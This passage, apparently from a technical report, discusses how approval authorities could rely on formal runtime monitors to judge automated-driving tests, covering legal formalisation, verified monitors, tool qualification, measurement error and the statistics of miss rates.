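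Robustness values can help here. Suppose the manufacturer reproduces 30 of the track runs in the simulator and compares the smallest margins of the two runs in each pair. In one pair, the car has 5.5 m to spare in the simulator and 3.9 m on the track. Both verdicts are "satisfied", so comparing verdicts would miss the 1.6 m difference. If the simulator never overstates the margin by more than 2 m in the 30 pairs, the manufacturer could treat simulated passes with less than 2 m to spare as doubtful and repeat some of them on the track. This threshold would apply only to situations similar to those in the 30 pairs.

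A safety case should also state how many runs ended in a violation or an inconclusive verdict and how the manufacturer handled them. An assessor who sees only passes can't tell whether the system never failed or the manufacturer removed the failed runs as faulty scenarios.

### Confirmatory tests

The authority or its technical service can check the manufacturer's evidence by running its own confirmatory tests. In April 2026 the European Commission proposed guidance, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, on how to choose the scenarios for these tests. The choice depends on the function, its operational design domain and the scenarios in the safety case, and the assessor may also consider the manufacturer's safety claims. The tests can be virtual if the toolchain is suitable, and can take place inside, at the edge of or outside the design domain.

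The same month, SAE International, an engineering standards organisation, proposed that the assessor could also ask for more evidence. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the assessor could name situations that the manufacturer had not tested, or vary the starting conditions and parameters of situations it had tested. The assessor would then compare the results with the original ones or with the system's expected behaviour.

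A formal requirement would be useful here. If the manufacturer has written the expected behaviour as a formula, the technical service can apply it to runs the manufacturer has never seen. For example, if the safety case includes a cut-in with a gap of 20 m and a speed difference of 20 km/h, the service could test one at 14 m and 25 km/h with the same monitor. If the car fails, either the function is worse than claimed or the formula is too strict for this situation, and the manufacturer has to explain which.

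A technical service would rarely save time by writing its own formulas. In the invented labour account for simulation campaigns, a formal requirement had saved as much labour as it required only after 2,000 runs, but a service may drive only 20 track tests. Precision is a better reason to use formulas, because an observer beside the track cannot see whether another car's sideways movement was visible for 0.72 s, as the cut-in rule in Regulation 157 requires. Two technical services using a common formula would also reach the same verdict on the same recording. The time saved could also matter for virtual tests with hundreds of variations.

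Tests outside the design domain need a separate requirement for leaving the domain, with a time limit for the response. Suppose a system may drive only in light rain, and the tester exposes it to a downpour. The correct response might be to ask the driver to take over or to stop on the shoulder. A monitor with the rule "always stay in the lane" would report a violation if the car pulled over, while a rule that applies only in light rain would be satisfied whatever the car did.

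The choice of monitor in one country can affect others, because countries recognise each other's approvals under the 1958 Agreement. In January 2026 the British representative explained that a paragraph on the competencies of approval authorities would apply only to the authority that grants the approval. If that authority accepts a monitor with a poor formula, vehicles approved on that basis can reach countries whose authorities never examined the formula.

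### After a software update

Automated driving functions change often, and the UN already regulates software updates under Regulation 156. A document on AI in vehicles, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, says that functions using machine learning do not keep learning on the road, and that if the manufacturer retrains the AI, the new version needs to be validated, verified and assessed again before release.

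The size of change that requires a new assessment by the authority is less settled. The follow-up work on the automated driving rules includes "system updates and thresholds". In October the Netherlands proposed an AI management system that would regulate the manufacturer's processes and avoid re-approval of updated models. If authorities accept this, they will examine fewer updates in detail and depend more on the manufacturer's own checks.

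Monitors are well suited to these checks because the formulas already exist. The manufacturer runs the old and new versions through the same scenarios and compares the verdicts. The table shows an invented result for 1,000 scenarios.

| | New version passes | New version fails |
|---|---|---|
| Old version passes | 985 | 4 |
| Old version fails | 9 | 2 |

A list of the scenarios whose results changed is more useful to an assessor than two pass rates. The update repairs nine failures and raises the pass rate from 98.9% to 99.4%, but it fails four scenarios that the old version passed. If those four are collisions with pedestrians and the nine were late lane changes, the manufacturer should not release the update.

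The manufacturer should keep the formulas fixed during the comparison. If a formula has to change, the manufacturer can use the old recordings to judge both versions by the new formula. Robustness values can provide a warning before any run fails, for instance if the typical margin has shrunk from 5 m to 2 m.

The method has limits. An update that allows the car to drive in snow needs new scenarios and probably new formulas, since the old ones may be based on a braking deceleration that is impossible on snow. If developers use the same 1,000 scenarios to improve every release, the function may get better at those scenarios without getting better at driving in general. To counter this, the authority could add some of its own scenarios after each major update.

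### Reports from vehicles in service

The draft guidance contains templates for in-service reports and thresholds for "critical occurrences", according to GlobalAutoRegs (2026). A monitor could search recorded drives for events that meet these definitions. In an example the drafters worked on in July, a system fails to reach a mitigated risk condition if, among other things, it does not enter a safe state in the way the manufacturer defined in the safety case. If the manufacturer wrote that definition as a formula, the same monitor could check the system against it before and after approval. The drafters postponed the question of when a badly chosen stopping place contributes to a collision.

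The stored data limit what such a monitor can decide. The June amendments require images to be recorded from seven seconds before an event to seven seconds after it, which is enough for a cut-in with a three-second limit but too short for a complete fallback. Under the limits in Regulation 157, a car travelling at 30 m/s would need about 17.5 s for a fallback, with 10 s for the driver to respond and 7.5 s to brake to a standstill. Time stamps for switching the system on and off may supply some of the missing information. The images also contain no distances, so another program has to estimate them, and it can miss a vehicle just as the car's own perception can.

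Outsiders could repeat the analysis only if they had the data. Proposed guidance would require access to the stored data through an interface that follows a public standard, so an authority could use its own monitor. Because the manufacturer decides which events its fleet detects and reports, an authority might want to check a sample of drives without a reported event.

The European Commission has examined simpler measures for detecting danger in service. It tested them on SHRP2, a collection of recorded drives with 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. If a crash and a normal drive are picked at random, the distance to the vehicle ahead ranks the crash as more dangerous 88.3% of the time, and time to collision does so 83.2% of the time.

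This result is useful for comparing fleets or tracking changes over time, but too weak for selecting individual reports. A measure of this quality might detect 80% of crashes while wrongly flagging 20% of normal drives. At Waymo's rate of 1.28 crashes per million miles, a monitor that classified each mile separately would flag about 200,000 of a million miles and detect roughly one crash. Near-crashes are more common, and a manufacturer will usually learn of a crash anyway, but most alarms would still be false. A formula that also accounts for who moved into the lane and how the car responded should do better.

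### Valet parking under EU law

The European Union has had its own rules for fully automated vehicles since 2022. In the opening recitals of Regulation 2022/1426, the European Commission explains that the manufacturer's documentation supplements performance requirements and tests. The regulation thus gives tests a larger role than the UN rules do. *Interpretation of EU Regulation 2022/1426*, edited by Ciuffo, Dona and colleagues (2024), is an official interpretation, and a supplement from the European Commission (2025) covers the tests that the approval authority conducts itself.

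The amendment of March 2026 adds a section on automated valet parking and lifts the limit of 1,500 registrations per vehicle type and year for such systems. Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026), the car may drive no faster than 30 km/h while parking itself. It must avoid all collisions with road users or obstacles that cut in, cross or are in its path. The approval authority sets the pass and fail criteria based on the regulation's requirements and scenarios. An authority that wanted to use a monitor could therefore write the formulas itself rather than wait for a manufacturer to propose them.

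One test shows how much it would have to add. The tester places an object in the path of the moving car, for example behind a curve or within a metre of the top of a ramp. The car must stop before the object and continue once the path is free. As a formula, this becomes:

always [ object in path ⇒ no contact ] ∧ always [ path becomes free ⇒ within T seconds the car moves on ]

The regulation's description of the test gives no value for the time limit T. Without a limit, the monitor could never report a violation, so the authority has to choose one, such as 30 s. In another test, the car must "proportionately react" to an object beside its path, which requires much more interpretation.

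The authority also depends on the manufacturer to specify the safety distance, the maximum speed and the "smallest relevant object" for the test. The regulation defines this object as the smallest vulnerable road user that the system can detect and react to. If a system recognises adults but not small children, a test with an adult-sized object follows the definition, and the monitor correctly returns "satisfied". The system would still break the general rule against collisions if a small child crossed its path. The authority can request additional scenarios and should do so here.

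### The United States and China

In the United States, the new rules create no obligation by themselves. Countries that belong to the 1998 Agreement are expected to start procedures for adopting all or part of a global regulation, and to notify WP.29 if they cannot, according to NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026). In January 2026, NHTSA asked whether the draft was technically feasible, whether it conflicted with federal standards and how it might affect innovation. It is now updating its voluntary guidance and is accepting comments until 31 July 2027. The planned topics include safety cases and advanced testing methods.

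China has moved faster. Its representative told GRVA in January that the national regulation would build on the global draft and add more detailed provisions. The mandatory standard, GB 44721:2026, appeared on 30 July 2026. It applies to new vehicle types from 1 July 2027 and to all types a year later. It covers systems whether or not they require a driver who is ready to take over.

Some of its provisions are easier to monitor than those in the UN text. If a system needs a driver and the driver fails to take over, the car must be able to change lanes, switch on its hazard lights and aim to stop at the roadside. Afterwards, nobody may reactivate the system until the powertrain has been restarted. A simple state machine can check this rule from three recorded signals: the start of the manoeuvre, the restart and the reactivation. The roadside stop is harder to judge, because the car must also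 avoid obstructing traffic, and it may stop in its lane if a severe failure makes the roadside unsafe.

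## Evidence a regulator would need

A manufacturer might submit 10,000 simulated cut-ins, each with a monitor's verdict of "satisfied". An approval authority can rely on these verdicts only if the monitor's formula correctly expresses the regulation, the program evaluates the formula correctly, and the recorded positions and speeds are accurate enough. Experts who watch the same runs should also reach the same verdicts. A mistake at any of these points can cause a false pass, so each needs its own evidence.

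### From the legal text to the formula

Having several people formalise the same rule separately shows how much the result depends on who does it. The two students who formalised Regulation 157 produced different versions, and people disagree even about much simpler rules. Practical Ethics' *Strict-ish liability* describes an American experiment in which 52 programmers, working alone, each wrote a program to issue speeding tickets for the same hour-long commute. All of them had the car's speed and the speed limit as numbers. Some programs issued no tickets, while others issued one for every recorded value above the limit. With one value per second, ten minutes of slight speeding could bring 600 tickets or none. The programmers had to decide whether a continuous stretch of speeding was one offence or many. An approval test that counts violations per 1,000 km would require the same decision.

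Legal training does not remove such differences. In *Encoding legislation*, Witt, Huggins and colleagues (2023) had three legally trained people translate parts of the Australian Copyright Act into code. In the first week they worked alone, and their versions were on average 4.27% similar. In the second week they spent two hours agreeing on key terms, then translated other parts alone, and the similarity rose to 57.64%. The change of text may explain some of the rise. The percentages also measure how similar the written code is, and two formulas that are written differently can give the same verdict on every run. An authority should therefore apply competing translations to the same recordings and examine the runs on which they disagree.

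Agreeing on terms first makes sense when a team is writing a formula, but it is less useful for checking one, because people who use the same definition will also repeat any mistakes in it.

Lawyers can catch some of these mistakes. *Formalising and Monitoring Traffic Rules for Autonomous Vehicles in Isabelle/HOL*, written in 2017 by Rizaldi, Keinholz and colleagues, a team of computer scientists and lawyers, formalises part of the German law on overtaking. Under that law, a driver moving left to overtake must not "endanger" anyone following. Legal commentaries and court decisions allow the overtaking driver to make a follower slow down if the follower can do so safely. The formula therefore requires a safe distance to the vehicles behind in the left lane, and a lawyer can easily check this interpretation.

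Their formula for returning to the right lane "as soon as possible" is harder to understand. It requires the car to start returning exactly when it is a safe distance ahead of the car it has overtaken. In the group's simulated example, a car at 16.7 m/s overtakes one at 11.1 m/s. Both can brake at 8 m/s², and the reaction time is 1 s. Because the overtaking car is so much faster, the safe distance is only 11.1 + 11.1²/16 − 16.7²/16, or about 1.4 m. Few driving instructors would want a car to pull in that close. The simulated car returned later than the formula requires and failed the rule.

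Rizaldi and colleagues then tried a weaker formula, under which the car may return only when the distance is safe, and the run passed. But this version never requires the car to return, so a car that stayed in the left lane for 50 km would also pass. Researchers can reasonably weaken a formula to find out why a run failed, but a manufacturer who could do so after a failed approval test could pass almost anything. The authority therefore needs to accept the formulas before testing and review every later change. Lawyers should also see what a formula requires in several concrete runs, including some close to the limit, because its wording alone may look harmless.

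An authority could save manufacturers much of this work by publishing a reference version of each formula, with example runs and their correct verdicts. Research groups have produced material for this, but it still needs legal review. *Formalizing Traffic Rules for Machine Interpretability* (2020), which covers German dual carriageways, reports gaps in the legal definitions and leaves verification by legal experts to future work. *When logic lays down the law* (2018) finds that parts of a road transport regulation are ambiguous, even though computers are supposed to enforce it automatically.

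The US Federal Highway Administration has worked on a proof of concept that connects a database of traffic laws to an automated driving platform. The car can download the rules before a trip or receive them when it enters a new area. The database is meant to help the car plan its driving, but a monitor could also use it, and any error in the database would then affect both. If an entry gave a limit of 100 km/h where the legal limit is 80, the car would drive too fast and the monitor would not flag it.

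Somebody also has to maintain the reference version of each formula. A standards organisation could draft it, but an authority should decide what it means, because manufacturers have an interest in lenient formulas. Witt and colleagues cite Australia's automated "robodebt" system as a warning, because its legal errors led the government to raise hundreds of thousands of wrong welfare debts. Each verdict should include the version number of its formula, so that the authority can find the affected approvals when someone discovers an error.

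### Proving the program correct

A proof assistant is a program that checks every step of a proof written by people. Rizaldi and colleagues used one called Isabelle to prove parts of their monitor correct, then used it to generate the code from the proved definitions.

Such a proof can reveal errors that are easy to miss in a formula. The distance formula in the Munich motorway rules compares the points at which two vehicles would stop. Suppose a car at 30 m/s follows a lorry at 25 m/s. The car reacts after 0.4 s and brakes at 8 m/s², while the lorry brakes at 5 m/s². The formula gives a minimum gap of 12 + 56.25 − 62.5, or about 5.8 m. But with a gap of 8 m, the car would hit the lorry about 1.4 s after the lorry began to brake, while both were still moving. Rizaldi and colleagues had to treat this case separately to complete their proof, and their program requires a gap of 10.6 m. The simpler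 formula is reliable if the vehicle in front brakes at least as hard as the one behind.

VeriMon is a more general monitor that can check many formulas. Schneider, Basin and colleagues proved in Isabelle that it works correctly for every formula it accepts (*A Formally Verified Monitor for Metric First-Order Temporal Logic*). The table compares the two proofs.

| | Rizaldi and colleagues | VeriMon |
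|---|---|---|
| What the proof shows | The distance check is correct for the assumed braking and reaction times. A reported lane change really occurs in the recorded positions. | Every result it reports is correct, and it eventually reports every result it should. |
| What users must still trust | Isabelle's code generator and the rounding of decimal numbers | Isabelle's code generator, the programs that read formulas and recordings, and about 130 lines of connecting code |
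| What the proof leaves open | Whether the formulas match the law and the recording is accurate | The same, and whether another program calculated the distances correctly |

VeriMon's formulas describe named events and their order in time, but they cannot calculate a braking distance. Another program has to work out whether each gap is safe and pass the answer to VeriMon. If that program compares only stopping points, the information VeriMon receives about the lorry will be wrong, even though VeriMon evaluates it correctly.

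Authorities could also use a verified monitor to test unverified ones. Schneider and colleagues generated thousands of random formulas and recordings and compared VeriMon's results with those of two established monitors, MonPoly and DejaVu. They found two programming errors in MonPoly. One produced a violation at a point after the end of the recording. The other was in a heavily optimised part of the code and affected only formulas of a particular form. DejaVu had three problems, all with formulas that compare values. It could not read formulas made up only of comparisons, and in two other cases its results departed from the standard meaning of the logic. A technical service could run the same kind of comparison on a manufacturer's monitor without seeing its source code.

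VeriMon, the verified program, processed about 4,000 events per second on a test formula, compared with 23,000 for MonPoly. The difference matters little for recorded drives. If each of the 377,568 entries in the Dortmund platoon's recording of an eight-minute drive counted as one event, VeriMon would need about a minute and a half to process them. *Formalization of a Monitoring Algorithm for Metric First-Order Temporal Logic* (Schneider and Traytel, 2019) contains the proof in a form that Isabelle can check again, so an assessor doesn't have to take it on trust.

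### Qualifying the program as a tool

Few manufacturers will prove their monitors correct. Industry more often uses tool qualification, a procedure for deciding how much evidence a program needs before engineers may rely on its output.

Under ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for road vehicles, a software tool's confidence level, from 1 to 3, depends on whether a fault in the tool could introduce an error into the product or let one go unnoticed, and on how likely someone is to discover the tool's fault. A faulty monitor that judges tests can let an error go unnoticed. If engineers review every run, they will probably notice the fault, so the monitor would be at level 1, which requires no qualification. If nobody looks at the passed runs, the monitor is likely to be at level 3. The manufacturer can then qualify it, for example by testing it against its specification, assessing how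 its developers worked or developing it under a safety standard.

Aviation qualifies software tools under DO-330, which has five levels. A tool that can miss an error but cannot introduce one is at the lowest, TQL-5. The applicant must specify what the tool has to do and show that it does so in the environment where engineers will use it. If the applicant also uses the tool's results to justify leaving out other checks, the level rises to TQL-4 for the two most critical classes of aircraft software, and the applicant must provide evidence about how the tool was developed. A road authority could adopt this distinction, since a monitor that replaces a human review needs better evidence than one that accompanies it.

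Qualification has a practical advantage over the Isabelle proofs because it covers the whole program in use. A good set of tests would include a recording with ten values per second, which the emissions program EMROAD processed as a trip ten times as long. But testing covers only a finite number of cases, whereas VeriMon's proof applies to all inputs. Neither method checks whether the formula expresses the right rule, so a fully qualified tool can still enforce the wrong one.

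The monitor deserves this attention even though it never controls the car. *Monitoring with Verified Guarantees* (2021) argues that a monitor in a safety-critical system is a critical component. It focuses mainly on monitors that can trigger emergency procedures, but a monitor whose verdicts decide an approval could affect every vehicle of that type. The paper extends Lola, the language of the first road emissions monitor, with annotations for proving properties of a monitor's specification.

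### Accuracy of the recorded values

Neurohr and colleagues recommend choosing sensors explicitly for their accuracy, so that the safety argument can later justify the choice. The manufacturer should work back from the monitor's verdict to calculate how much error is allowable in each measurement.

In the Munich example, where a car at 30 m/s follows one at 25 m/s and both brake at 8 m/s², the required gap was 29.2 m. If the rear car's measured speed is 0.5 m/s too low, the true requirement is 2.1 m larger. If the front car's measured speed is also 0.5 m/s too high, the requirement grows by another 1.5 m, to almost 33 m. A gap of 31 m would then pass with a margin of 1.8 m, although it is too short. Improving the position accuracy from 50 cm to 5 cm would hardly help, because most of the error comes from the speeds.

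The evidence for this link is a comparison of the measurements with those from more accurate instruments on a sample of drives, in the same weather and at the same distances as in the tests. The manufacturer can then give the monitor the measured error limits, so that it can return "inconclusive" when the error could change the verdict.

Simple checks can find recordings that are plainly wrong. In *Tree-Based Scenario Classification*, Schallau and colleagues suggest formulas that test the data themselves, for instance by checking that there is exactly one vehicle under test, that no vehicle is on two lanes at once and that no vehicle's position lies beyond the end of its lane. A recording that fails such a check should not be used to judge the driving. These formulas won't detect a pedestrian who is missing from the recording, so the most important tests still need independent position measurements.

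### A blinded comparison with experts

Even if the formula, program and measurements all look sound, the authority should compare the verdicts with human judgement. An invented trial for one rule could work as follows:

1. The manufacturer fixes the formula and the program version before anyone selects the runs.
2. The technical service selects 1,000 runs, including many violations and many borderline cases, and puts them in random order.
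3. Three assessors judge every run separately, using the legal text, video and measured distances. They don't see the formula, the monitor's verdicts or each other's answers, and they may answer "cannot decide".
4. The assessors discuss the runs on which they disagree, still without seeing the monitor's verdicts. They record those on which they cannot agree.
5. Someone else compares the results and examines every false pass individually.

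The service should also show each assessor some runs twice. If an assessor gives the same run two different answers, the monitor can't be expected to match both.

| Assessors' final judgement | Monitor: satisfied | Monitor: violated | Monitor: inconclusive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule broken (320 runs) | 2 | 310 | 8 |
| Rule kept (640 runs) | 601 | 19 | 20 |
| No agreement (40 runs) | 15 | 12 | 13 |

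The monitor missed 2 of 320 violations (0.6%) and raised false alarms in 19 of 640 compliant runs (3%). The assessors could not agree on 4% of the runs. The authority should publish these figures separately, because a single agreement rate can be misleading. In a campaign where 2% of the runs break the rule, a program that always returned "satisfied" would be right 98% of the time.

Published comparisons fall short of this design. *DriveDNA* (2026) reports that a human auditor checked 240 automatically labelled passages of driving and agreed with 93% of the labels, excluding 12 passages marked "unsure". The auditor saw each label while judging it, which may have encouraged agreement. Agreement was lowest for passages labelled as having an unusually large or small headway, at 84%, or 21 of 30 if the unsure answers are included.

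*DriveJudge* (2026) chose its thresholds to maximise agreement with human judgements of driving quality, and reached 93.8% agreement on the same data. The figure may be lower on new drives, so an approval trial needs runs that were not used to tune the thresholds.

Experts also disagree with one another. *ScenicRules* (2026) compares a ranked set of formal rules with people's preferences between pairs of drives, and the two differ in about 20% of cases. Individuals typically agreed with the group's overall preference only about 84% of the time, so no set of rules could have matched everyone. The study measured preferences rather than legal judgements, but a Queensland test in the proceedings edited by Borges and colleagues found something similar for overtaking. Participants agreed with the automatic verdict in 84% of clear cases and 59% of borderline ones.

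The trial should therefore measure agreement among the assessors with a statistic that corrects for chance. A common one is kappa, (P − C) / (1 − C), where P is the observed agreement and C the agreement expected by chance. If two assessors each pass 95% of the runs, they would agree on 90.5% by chance alone, so an observed agreement of 94.5% gives a kappa of only 0.42. In *AutoMT* (2025), experts rated test rules that language models had extracted from traffic law. They approved 93.3% of the rules for Germany and 94.4% for California, but kappa was 0.421 for Germany and 0.941 for California. If kappa for a rule is as low as the German value, the authority should clarify the rule before concluding that the monitor is at fault.

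### How many violations are enough

The number of violations in the trial determines how small a miss rate it can demonstrate. To show with 95% confidence that the miss rate is below p, the monitor must detect every one of n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p) independent violations. This is the same formula that gave 275 million miles for fatal accidents.

| Miss rate to rule out | Violations needed with no false pass |
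|---|---|
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

One false pass raises the number of violations needed to show a miss rate below 1% from 299 to 473, and two raise it to 628. In the invented trial, the monitor falsely passed two of 320 violations, so its true miss rate could be as high as about 2%.

Only runs with a violation count towards these numbers, because a monitor can't miss a violation that didn't happen. If the function breaks a rule in 1% of its runs, the service needs about 30,000 runs to collect 300 violations. At two minutes per run, each assessor would spend 1,000 hours watching the runs.

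Engineers can produce violations more easily by seeding faults. They deliberately make the function worse, for example by delaying its braking by a second or making it ignore vehicles that cut in from the left, and run it through ordinary scenarios. They can then use the simulator's exact positions to check whether the car broke a numerical rule, and measure how many violations each assessor misses. On a test track, a driver can stage some of the violations.

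The trial would be too easy if all the seeded faults were large. A monitor that detects a gap of 5 m may still miss one of 28 m where the rule requires 29.2 m. Engineers can also seed faults in the monitor's formula, for example by changing a limit of 3 s to 30 s. If the altered monitor gives the same verdicts on all the test runs, the runs are too weak to reveal that kind of error.

The calculation assumes that the violations are independent, but seeded faults easily break this assumption. Suppose an engineer seeds ten faults and simulates 30 variations of each. If the monitor always detects either all or none of the variations of a fault, the 300 runs contain only ten independent results, and they rule out only miss rates above 26%, rather than above 1%. Seeding many different faults therefore gives stronger evidence than simulating many variations of a few.

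The runs must also represent the situations in which the authority will use the monitor. A monitor normally returns the same verdict on the same recording, so its miss rate depends entirely on which violations occur. A monitor that handles bends incorrectly could detect 3,000 violations on straight roads and still miss every violation on a bend. To rule out a 1% miss rate separately for straight roads, bends, slip roads, rain and darkness, the authority needs about 1,500 violations in total.

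Researchers have rarely measured the rates of false passes and false alarms for traffic rules. *Formalizing Traffic Rules for Machine Interpretability* leaves identifying them to later work. Yu and colleagues counted errors for their Chinese lane-change threshold, which missed 8 of 33 cases in which a car disturbed the driver behind. That is enough to reject the threshold for approval without collecting 300 violations.

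### Passes in which the rule never applied

A run without a cut-in automatically satisfies a rule about cut-ins, and such passes can make up most of a test campaign. If the monitor registered a cut-in during only 400 of a manufacturer's 10,000 runs, the other 9,600 provide no evidence about how the function handles cut-ins. If all 400 passed, they rule out a failure rate above 0.75% at 95% confidence, whereas 10,000 passes with cut-ins would have ruled out a rate above 0.03%.

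The monitor should report how often each rule applied, and the authority should count only the runs in which it applied. Coverage figures like those of Schallau and colleagues also help, because they show which situations a recording contained. They don't help if the formula for identifying a situation is wrong, as with the cut-in chart whose timing condition could never be met. For each rule, the manufacturer should include at least one run with a seeded fault and show that the monitor reports the violation.

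A failure can also prevent the rule from applying. The overtaking monitor of Rizaldi and colleagues registers an overtake only when the car has moved left and returned to its original lane. If the car swerves in front of a faster vehicle and crashes in the left lane, the monitor discards the incomplete manoeuvre, so the rule against endangering others never applies and the manoeuvre would pass.

*TrafficSignBench* (2026) is a set of simulated tests for obeying traffic signs. If a car crashes halfway through a turn, it may not have disobeyed the sign yet, and nobody can tell whether it would have. The benchmark's main score therefore combines obeying the sign with reaching the destination. This works well for ranking driving programs, but an approval test should report the two results separately, because a car that stops safely before the destination is very different from one that crashes.

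### Dangerous driving that breaks no written rule

A car can obey every formula that a monitor checks and still drive dangerously, for example by braking hard for no reason in a situation the rules don't cover, or by passing a group of children at the speed limit. Human drivers have a general duty of care that applies in such cases. Sogokon, Yuksek and colleagues (2023), in *Specifying Autonomous System Behaviour*, note that "reasonable care" is ambiguous and depends on social norms that can change. They compare the examiner in a driving test to a monitor that applies a personal interpretation of the rules. Unlike a monitor that only checks formulas, an examiner can also fail a candidate for behaviour that no written rule covers.

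Sogokon and colleagues also discuss Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a set of five rules that the company Mobileye expressed mathematically. Critics objected that the rules aim to stop an automated vehicle from causing accidents, rather than to make it avoid them altogether. That is too strong a description of the whole set, because one rule requires the car to avoid an accident if it can do so without causing another. But the objection is a fair warning about formulas that assign blame, because a car may be blameless when another driver ignores its right of way and still have had time to brake.

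Supporters of monitors can reply that verdicts only supplement other evidence, such as crash data, hazard analysis and expert review. This is a good answer if that evidence would reveal the dangers that the formulas miss. An authority can test this by also asking the assessors in the blinded comparison whether they consider each run safe. If, for example, they judge 40 runs unsafe and 12 of these broke no formal rule, the manufacturer has to show which other part of the safety case would have revealed the danger in those 12.

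Presenting a monitor as a supplement conflicts with the main economic reason for using one, which is that people no longer have to watch every run. In the labour account for simulation campaigns, a person checked only 50 of 1,000 runs. If 1% of the passed runs contain a danger that no rule covers, 50 random checks have about a 40% chance of finding at least one of them. The chance reaches 95% at about 300 checks, which take ten hours. A manufacturer that presents its monitor this way should budget for those hours.

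### How much reliance the evidence supports

The necessary evidence depends on what people still do after the monitor has returned its verdict. The miss rates in the table are suggestions.

| Use of the monitor | What people still do | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Screening runs during development | Judge every run that will later serve as evidence | A trial with seeded faults that rules out a miss rate above 5% |
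| Supporting a safety case | Review alarms, inconclusive runs and a random sample of passes | Legally reviewed formulas, a qualified program, known measurement errors, and a blinded comparison that rules out a miss rate above 1% for each main type of situation |
| Replacing a human verdict | Decide inconclusive cases and appeals | Formulas controlled by the authority, a verified program or two independent ones, independent measurements, and a miss rate below 0.1% or clearly below that of human assessors |

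Using monitors for screening is justified now for many rules, because a missed violation usually only delays the discovery of a fault. A safety case can use a monitor's verdicts on numerical rules, such as speed limits and following distances, once the manufacturer has done the trial. Replacing a human verdict with a monitor's is defensible only for rules that require no judgement, because a larger sample cannot settle what a word like "endanger" means.

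Tired assessors probably miss far more than 0.1% of violations, so requiring a monitor to achieve that rate may seem too strict. The authority should test the assessors on the same seeded faults and could accept a monitor that does clearly better. But a monitor repeats its mistakes in every test, so a slightly better average would not be enough if the monitor missed every violation of one kind.

No approval authority or technical service appears to have published a maximum miss rate for monitors or the results of a trial like this one. FHWA's work concerns giving cars access to traffic law, and the British Department for Transport has proposed testing automated lane keeping systems for compliance with the relevant traffic rules. Technical services could start by running a monitor alongside their normal tests without showing its verdicts to the assessors. If one service carried out 50 approvals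 with 20 track tests each, and 3% of the runs broke a rule, it would collect only 30 violations. If the monitor caught them all, that would be enough to rule out a miss rate above about 10%. Ten services that pooled their recordings could lower that limit to about 1%.
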